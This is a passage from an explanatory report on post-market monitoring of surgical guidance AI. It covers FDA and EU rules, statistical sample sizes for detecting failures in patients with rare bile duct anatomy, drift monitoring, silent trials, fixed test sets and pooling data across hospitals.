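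The act has its own version of a change control plan. If the maker specifies a change in advance and the original assessment covers it, the change doesn't count as a "substantial modification" that requires a new assessment. For systems that keep learning in use, the maker must reduce the risk that biased outputs will feed back into later learning.

These high-risk duties don't yet apply to medical devices. The act as adopted in 2024 set them to start on 2 August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as August 2028. Until they apply, the Medical Device Regulation is the main source of monitoring duties for surgical AI in Europe.

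### New steps in 2026

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. The discussion paper's topics include monitoring after sale, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The discussion paper also raises the possibility of a device changing without its maker doing anything. A device can be built on another company's general-purpose model, and that company may change the model (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026).

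If a guidance system relied on such a model, the way it handled an unusually placed duct could change suddenly. The maker could prevent this by contracting for a fixed version. The FDA also asked for views on a voluntary scheme in which model developers would give it confidential information about their models. Device makers would still have to show that their own products were safe.

In late September, the FDA issued draft guidance on what makers of surgical robots should submit before sale. Kelly (2026), in *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*, reports that the 50-page draft covers delays in the system's response, control of the instruments, the surgeon's view, software, clinical data, labelling and training, among other topics. Several of these matter for surgical guidance AI because an overlay that lags or covers tissue can mislead a surgeon. RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for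 limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance* reports that industry and patient groups want narrower cybersecurity requirements and answers to questions about animal tests and simulation.

On 1 October the FDA published its guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency aims to finish the surgical robot guidance and its guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life, which has been a draft since January 2025. It also plans to draft advice on generative AI. These are goals for the following 12 months, and one of the seven documents it plans to finalize was carried over from the year before.

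The FDA held a workshop on 2–3 December about robots that can act autonomously or that a surgeon controls from a distance. The FDA's *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities* (2026) says the aim was to exchange ideas that would help in evaluating benefits and risks. RAPS's *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise* reports that the agency has authorised more than 50 robotic systems. Greater autonomy would make rare anatomy more dangerous, because a robot that moves by itself leaves the surgeon less time to notice a wrong picture of the anatomy.

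The step most relevant to monitoring is a contract between the FDA and ECRI, a US patient safety nonprofit. ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, described it at a conference on 18 November, and ECRI (2026) formally announced it on 3 December. According to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), ECRI will help develop a way to measure how AI devices perform over time in hospitals, and is looking for US hospitals to take part. Schabacker gave no timetable or contract value and named no hospitals, so the project is still a plan and has no results yet.

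ECRI also now accepts reports of errors involving AI through its existing network for reporting device problems. It investigates the reports and tells the people who submitted them what it found, which may encourage surgeons to report a mislabelled duct even if nobody was hurt. Like MAUDE, the network depends on someone noticing the error. If participating hospitals record every operation and note each patient's anatomy, the contract could add information that reports can't provide.

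Schabacker also urged hospitals to decide in advance who can override a device, who can suspend its use across a unit, and who can put it back into service. A surgeon can switch off a surgical overlay for one patient. But if the overlay has mislabelled two stray ducts in a month, someone needs the authority to stop other surgeons from relying on it while the maker investigates.

### Fast updates and caution

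The best argument for fast updates is that a delay leaves patients exposed to a known failure. Suppose surgeons use a system in 50,000 operations a year. 500 of the patients have a particular anatomical variant, and the system gives a wrong output for 20% of them. If one wrong output in ten leads to an injury, ten patients a year are injured. An update that cuts the error rate to 5% would prevent 7.5 of those injuries a year, so a six-month wait for review would allow about four injuries that the update could have prevented.

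But the update could also affect the other 49,500 patients. If wrong outputs became just 0.15 percentage points more common among them, about 74 more patients a year would get one. If those errors caused injuries at the same rate, they would cancel the benefit. Surgeons may catch errors more easily in familiar anatomy, in which case it would take a slightly larger increase to cancel the benefit. Even so, a test would need thousands of patients to detect such a small change.

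The TruDi and ARVIS recalls show that faulty software changes reach hospitals. An update also makes some of surgeons' experience out of date. A surgeon who has learned that an overlay fails when the ducts lie low in the picture may not know where the new version fails.

A maker can protect patients quickly by warning users before a new model is ready. When Acclarent found the curette fault, it told customers to stop using the instrument with the system until they had the corrected software. Surgical Theater told hospitals to check SpineAR's alignment in another view. The maker of an overlay that mislabels stray ducts could likewise warn surgeons immediately and tell them which independent check to use.

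The maker could then run the new version in the background, as Mascagni's team did with its models, while surgeons still saw the old one. Reviewers would need to examine only the recordings where the two versions disagreed, and a surgeon could check those for unusual ducts before the new labels appeared on screen. This could show whether the repair had created a new problem, but it wouldn't find variants that both versions mislabel in the same way.

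## How many cases it takes to detect a failure on rare anatomy

A hospital can learn how a guidance system handles a rare variant only from patients who have that variant. If 1% of patients have it, finding 300 of them takes about 30,000 operations. Even if the system failed in none of the 300, the hospital could only rule out failure rates above about 1%.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system labels the ducts correctly in 300 patients with the variant. It may be perfect, or it may have a small failure rate and have been lucky. If it fails in 1% of such patients, the chance of 300 correct results in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A higher failure rate would make the run even less likely, so 1% is roughly the highest rate that fits the result. After n cases without a failure, the general rule is:

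highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 / n

If no failures occur in n cases, the rule of three puts the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate at about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons for any n above 30. Some surgeons were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or no complications, and Eypasch and colleagues warned that bile ducts do get cut.

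The rule assumes that reviewers notice every failure. If they catch only half, 300 cases with no reported failures are compatible with a failure rate of 2%. One observed failure in 300 cases raises the upper limit to 1.6%, and lowering it to 1% would take a total of about 474 cases with no second failure.

The number of operations needed depends on how common the variant is. The case report *Cholecystohepatic duct detected during laparoscopic cholecystectomy* gives a frequency of 0.7–1.2% for a duct that drains part of the liver straight into the gallbladder. At that rate, collecting 300 cases would take 25,000 to 43,000 operations. Only 16 cases of double cystic duct are known worldwide, far short of 300. A system that got all 16 right could still fail in up to 17% of such patients.

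Large failures are much easier to find. If a system mislabels the ducts in 20% of patients with a variant, someone who checks its labels against the real anatomy in 14 such patients has a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. If 1% of patients have the variant, it takes only about 1,400 operations to reach 14 of them.

### How averages hide harm

Injuries are harder to interpret than wrong labels, because surgeons also injure bile ducts without any software. Researchers therefore have to compare a group of operations that used the system with a group that didn't. They usually accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if the groups don't really differ (5% two-sided significance), and a 20% chance of missing a real difference of the expected size (80% power). With injury rates p₁ and p₂, the number of patients needed is:

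patients per group ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 comes from the two accepted error rates. The squared difference in the denominator matters most, because detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many patients.

If a system doubled major bile duct injuries from 0.3% to 0.6% in all patients, the formula gives about 7,800 patients per group. Now suppose it has no effect on typical patients but raises injuries tenfold, from 0.3% to 3%, in the 1% who have a variant. The overall rate becomes:

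0.99 × 0.3% + 0.01 × 3% = 0.327%

A difference that small takes about 670,000 patients per group. The two groups together would exceed all the gallbladder removals in the United States in a year, and by the end the system would have caused about 180 extra injuries. If researchers know who has the variant, they can compare those patients alone and need about 350 per group:

| Harm to detect | Injury rates compared | Patients compared, per group | Operations, per group |
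|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling in everyone | 0.3% and 0.6% | 7,800 | 7,800 |
| Tenfold rise in a 1% variant, anatomy not recorded | 0.3% and 0.327% | 670,000 | 670,000 |
| Tenfold rise in a 1% variant, anatomy recorded | 0.3% and 3% | 350 | 35,000 |
| Doubling in a 1% variant that is already riskier | 1% and 2% | 2,300 | 230,000 |

The estimate of 350 is slightly low because researchers would expect only about one injury in the first group and ten in the second. A more cautious formula for such small counts gives about 420.

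The last row is probably closer to reality. Injuries already seem to be three to eight times as common in patients with unusual ducts, so the fair comparison is between patients with the same variant whose surgeons did and didn't use the system. Using typical patients as the comparison group would attribute the added risk from the anatomy to the software.

Detecting a change in wrong labels requires far fewer patients than detecting a change in injuries, because wrong labels are more common. If an update raised the share of variant patients with wrong labels from 30% to 50%, about 90 variant patients per version would be enough to detect the increase.

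A trial also has to keep its groups separate. A surgeon who uses an overlay on Monday may operate differently without it on Tuesday. Mascagni, Sharan and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Quality Assurance in the Operating Room*, therefore favour assigning whole hospitals or surgeons at random, or a stepped-wedge trial, in which hospitals start using the system one after another in random order. These designs need more patients, because results within a hospital tend to be alike. The usual multiplier is:

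1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of patients per hospital, and ρ measures how alike patients in the same hospital are. With 500 patients per hospital and a ρ of 0.001, a modest value invented for this example, the number of patients needed rises from 7,800 to about 11,700. If the comparison includes only patients with a variant found in 1% of people, each hospital contributes only about five patients, so the increase is negligible.

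### What an update does to the count

Suppose surgeons use a system in 10,000 operations a year, and the maker releases a new version every year. Each version meets about 100 patients with a 1% variant before the next replaces it. After three years with no failures, there are two obvious ways to count:

| Method | Clean cases | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Restart at each version | 100 | 3% |
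| Pool all three versions | 300 | 1% |

The pooled figure of 1% applies to the average of the three versions. If the first two never fail and the latest fails in 3% of variant patients, the average is still 1%. Pooling therefore adds no information about the latest version unless the versions behave alike, and an update is a reason to doubt that they do.

Restarting is safer but leaves surgeons with almost no evidence just after a release. After 500 operations, they will have used the new version on about five patients with the variant. Five correct results are compatible with a failure rate as high as 45%.

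A compromise is to give older cases less weight. If each of the 200 older cases counts as half, the total is 200 and the limit is 1.5%. The right weight depends on what changed. Older cases could count almost fully if only a menu was corrected, but hardly at all if the network that labels ducts was retrained.

A better option is to run the new version on recordings of the earlier patients. If it gives the same labels for all 200 patients, the old evidence about labels still applies. If the labels differ for 12, an expert can review those 12 cases. The evidence about how surgeons reacted may no longer apply, particularly if the maker has also changed the colours or layout.

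All of this requires a record of which model version the surgeon used for each patient. Cosma and colleagues want makers to revalidate the model after each change, in proportion to the size of the change, and to document the validation instead of releasing updates without disclosing them. In the studies they reviewed, information about model versions was not consistently available.

### Drift monitoring

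Drift is a change in a model's data or performance after it enters use. A hospital can watch for it in three places:

- **Inputs:** brightness, blur, camera type, or the features a network extracts from each image.
- **Outputs:** confidence scores, the frequency of alerts, or how often the model reports a cystic duct.
- **Outcomes:** errors found on review, surgeons' overrides, bile leaks and injuries.

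Inputs and outputs are easy to monitor because software can record them automatically. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes an earlier chest X-ray system, CheXstray, that combines scanner information, the model's probabilities and image features into one drift score. CheXstray compares recent images with a reference set. Other monitors use a CUSUM chart, which adds up small departures from the expected value and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit.

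Outcomes are the most relevant evidence, but they are known late and experts need to check them. A bile duct injury, for example, may not be discovered until after the patient has gone home.

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, set out monitoring as a series of statistical tests. One asks whether the patients or images have changed. Another raises an alarm if:

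performance before − performance after > tolerated drop

Both tests compare one period with another, so neither can detect a failure that was present from the start. Suppose a system is right in 95% of typical patients and in 50% of those with a variant found in 1% of patients. Its overall accuracy in testing is 94.55%. If the share of variants and the error rates stay the same, accuracy will stay at that level in every later month, so there is no change to trigger an alarm.

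If the system suddenly began to fail in every patient with the variant, overall accuracy would fall to 94.05%. A monitor that tolerates a decline of two percentage points would not flag the drop.

There is an exception if the developers left unusual anatomy out of the reference data, because real patients would then differ from that data from the start. But a shift from 0% to 1% is small, and the monitor would more likely react to inflamed gallbladders, which developers also tend to leave out.

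A change that sets off an alarm can also be harmless. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* distinguishes among changes that a test can detect, changes that affect the model, and changes that make its results worse. A new camera, for example, might alter the images in ways that don't affect the model. The paper also warns that a model's outputs can stay nearly stable while it starts to fail in a subgroup.

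Drift monitoring is still useful because cameras and surgical techniques change. But to catch a failure present from the start, a hospital would need a fixed performance standard for patients with anatomical variants, such as an alarm if more than 5% of them get wrong labels. This works only if someone records the anatomy and checks the labels.

Few hospitals have published their experience with either kind of monitoring. In *State of the AI*, Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) describe increased monitoring of 17 algorithms that the Mayo Clinic built for its own radiologists. They found few practical accounts from elsewhere. According to a review that Dolin and colleagues cite, only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

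### Registries that record anatomy

National registries are already large enough for some of these comparisons. The Czech register mentioned earlier covered 76,345 planned gallbladder removals, which would include about 760 patients with a variant found in 1% of people. If surgeons had used a guidance system in half of those operations, there would be about 380 such patients in each group, enough to detect a tenfold rise in injuries. The register would need three extra fields: the patient's anatomy, whether the surgeon used a guidance system, and the software version.

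The anatomy field would be the hardest to fill in accurately. *Cholelithiasis With a Rare Branched Accessory Hepatic Duct* describes a 71-year-old man whose doctors imaged his bile ducts before surgery by MRI and by X-ray with dye. Neither method showed an obvious anomaly, although he had an unusual extra duct. A registry that relied on his scan reports would have listed his anatomy as typical.

Missed variants are a bigger problem for a study if they are in the patients who get injured. Suppose ten of 350 patients with a variant are injured, but nobody recognises the variant in five of those ten. The registry then shows five injuries in 345 patients, or about 1.5% instead of 3%, and researchers would need nearly 1,000 variant patients per group instead of 350.

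The registry can also err in the opposite direction and exaggerate the risk of having a variant. Doctors examine an injured patient's ducts closely before repairing them, and may discover a variant they would have missed in an uninjured patient. The best protection is for someone who doesn't know which patients were injured to assess every patient's anatomy from the same kind of scan or video.

A registry is also slow to detect a failure if there are few injuries. If surgeons choose which patients get the software, the patients treated with and without it may differ in other ways. For example, surgeons might use it for the hardest operations.

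### Stored video and model output

Keyhole surgery already produces a video, so a hospital could store it with the labels the surgeon saw. Reviewers could then find wrong labels that caused no harm. Mascagni and colleagues point out that conventional records don't contain near misses, and that only continuous video monitoring can capture them.

EndoDigest's clips of the surgeon cutting the cystic duct last two and a half minutes each, so an expert would need 1,250 hours to watch one clip from each of 30,000 operations. The expert would still miss some variants, because they would appear only in other parts of the recording.

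Hospitals could audit a random sample instead, as *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* proposes for X-rays that AI has passed as normal. Random audits work well for common errors but include few patients with rare anatomy. A 2% sample of 30,000 operations is 600 recordings, of which only about six would involve a variant found in 1% of patients.

Screening for likely variants first, using scan reports, cholangiograms or a separate program, would be more efficient. If the screen found 80% of variants and wrongly flagged 5% of other patients, experts would watch 1,725 clips (about 72 hours of video) instead of 30,000. The screen should not depend on the guidance model itself, which might fail to flag the same patients whose anatomy it misreads during surgery.

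Hospitals could also use the image-grouping method described earlier to search for failures without any record of patients' anatomy. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) tried this with a model that detects enlarged hearts on chest X-rays. They sorted 22,281 test images into 15 groups using the model's predictions and image features from another network. The smallest group had 223 images, or 1% of the total.

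The model was right on 87% of all images but only 61% of those in the worst group, where it labelled nearly every heart as enlarged. Grouping images by recorded information, such as age or sex, did not reveal this failure, because accuracy in those groups ranged from 80% to 94%. Pacemakers were a defining feature of another of the worst groups, though only 200 test images had labels for them.

This is encouraging for variants that make up about 1% of a dataset, but there are two obstacles. The strongest links were with how the X-ray was taken, such as the direction of the beam, and only a few groups had a clear medical explanation. A stray duct may change a video much less than a different camera angle does. Bissoto and colleagues also had a label for every image, which they needed to measure accuracy in any group.

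Storing surgical video also raises privacy problems, because a camera left running when the surgeon takes it out of the body can film faces. Mascagni and colleagues describe software that detects such frames and an application, EndoShare, that removes identifying details. They also find the legal rules on sharing surgical video unclear, and report that hospitals capture more of it when they combine clear policies with incentives such as training credits and legal protection for safety data.

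### Silent running

In a silent trial, a system processes real patients' data, but the people treating them don't see its output. A wrong label therefore can't mislead them, and reviewers can compare the labels with what the surgeon later found.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model at a children's hospital in Toronto that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys would need surgery for a blockage. In its original test, the model had an AUROC of 0.90, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The team then ran it silently from August to December 2020 on 523 kidney images from 150 patients. The AUROC fell to 0.50, and the model classed every kidney as blocked.

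The new patients were younger, and more of the blocked kidneys were on the right, so the team first added age and the side of the blockage to the model, but the AUROC rose only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format. The training images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and saving the new images as JPEGs raised the AUROC to 0.85. After retraining, the model reached 0.91 in a second silent trial with 202 patients.

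Five months of silent running caught a failure that would have affected everyone, but it was a poor test of rare anatomy. If a variant occurs in 1% of people, there is a 22% chance that none of 150 patients has it. The team checked subgroups by sex, side, ultrasound machine and postal code, but not by anatomical variant. The silent test of gallbladder models described earlier covered only three operations, so it had about a 3% chance of including even one patient with such a variant.

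Silent trials also vary in how well they check the output. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* screened 891 articles and included 75, most of which reported technical scores. Far fewer checked the model's output against what was true of the patients in the clinic. For surgical guidance, this check matters more than the score. If reviewers only compare the system's labels with the surgeon's operation note, they will miss the patients in whom both were wrong.

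There are no formal guidelines for such trials, but *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* requires developers to document how a system handles difficult inputs, including anatomy outside its training data, before it goes live. This way, they wouldn't have to wait for such patients to arrive by chance.

A silent trial delays use of the system. A hospital that removes 500 gallbladders a year would need almost three years to see 14 patients with a variant that occurs in 1% of patients, and if the system is good, other patients would go without its help in the meantime. A silent trial also can't show whether surgeons would follow the system's labels when they are wrong.

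### A fixed test set of variants

The permanent collection of known variants suggested earlier would avoid most of this waiting, because developers could test every version on it immediately. VerSe 2020, whose organisers chose half the patients for unusual anatomy, shows that such a collection is feasible for spines. Collecting cases without selecting for unusual anatomy is much less efficient. The SAGES challenge on the critical view of safety is gathering more than 1,000 gallbladder videos, but if they were selected at random, only about ten would show a variant found in 1% of patients.

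A fixed set is especially good for comparing versions, because both are tested on the same patients. Suppose the old version labels 80 of 100 variant cases correctly and the new one labels 70. If they had been tested on different patients, the gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.10). On the same patients, the new version may have corrected two old errors and made 12 new ones. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 1.3% of the time.

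A hundred cases still give only a rough failure rate. If the system makes 20 errors in those cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 13% to 29%. The rate also applies only to the kinds of variant in the collection, which are likely to be those that surgeons recognised and recorded.

Reusing the test set can make its results less reliable. If a maker tests 20 versions that each have a true accuracy of 80% and make unrelated errors, the best will score about 87% by luck. Cosma and colleagues recommend hiding test sets from developers and preventing repeated tuning to those sets. An independent body could hold the recordings and return only the results, though this would make it harder for the maker to work out why a version failed.

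The set needs new cases as cameras and techniques change. If its maintainers put these in a separate section, they can still compare every version of the AI on the same original cases. Experts also have to agree on the correct labels, ideally using an X-ray or later footage that shows where the duct went. Patients may have to consent to the long-term use of their recordings.

### Pooling across hospitals

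Sixty hospitals that each remove 500 gallbladders a year would together treat about 300 patients a year with a variant found in 1% of patients. If all 60 used the same version of a system and found no wrong labels in those 300 patients, they could conclude after a year that the failure rate for that variant was below about 1%. If the system were updated twice a year, each version would be used on only about 150 such patients, and the hospitals could conclude only that the rate was below 2%.

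The hospitals may not need to share video. In a federated system, each hospital analyses its own data and sends only summaries, such as the number of patients with a variant and the number with wrong labels. FAMOS is a proposal for monitoring medical AI this way, though its 2026 feasibility study used computer simulation. Federated analysis reduces the privacy risk but doesn't remove it. A count of one patient with a double cystic duct could still identify that person to anyone who knows the hospital.

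Pooled results are meaningful only if the hospitals define variants the same way and check them with equal care. A hospital that never looks for wrong labels will report none, making the system seem safer than it is in the pooled results. The average can also hide a problem at one site, such as a camera that the model handles badly, because each hospital contributes only about five variant patients a year.

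The main benefit is faster detection. If a system mislabelled the ducts in 20% of patients with the variant, the 60 hospitals would take less than three weeks to perform the 1,400 operations needed to notice the problem.
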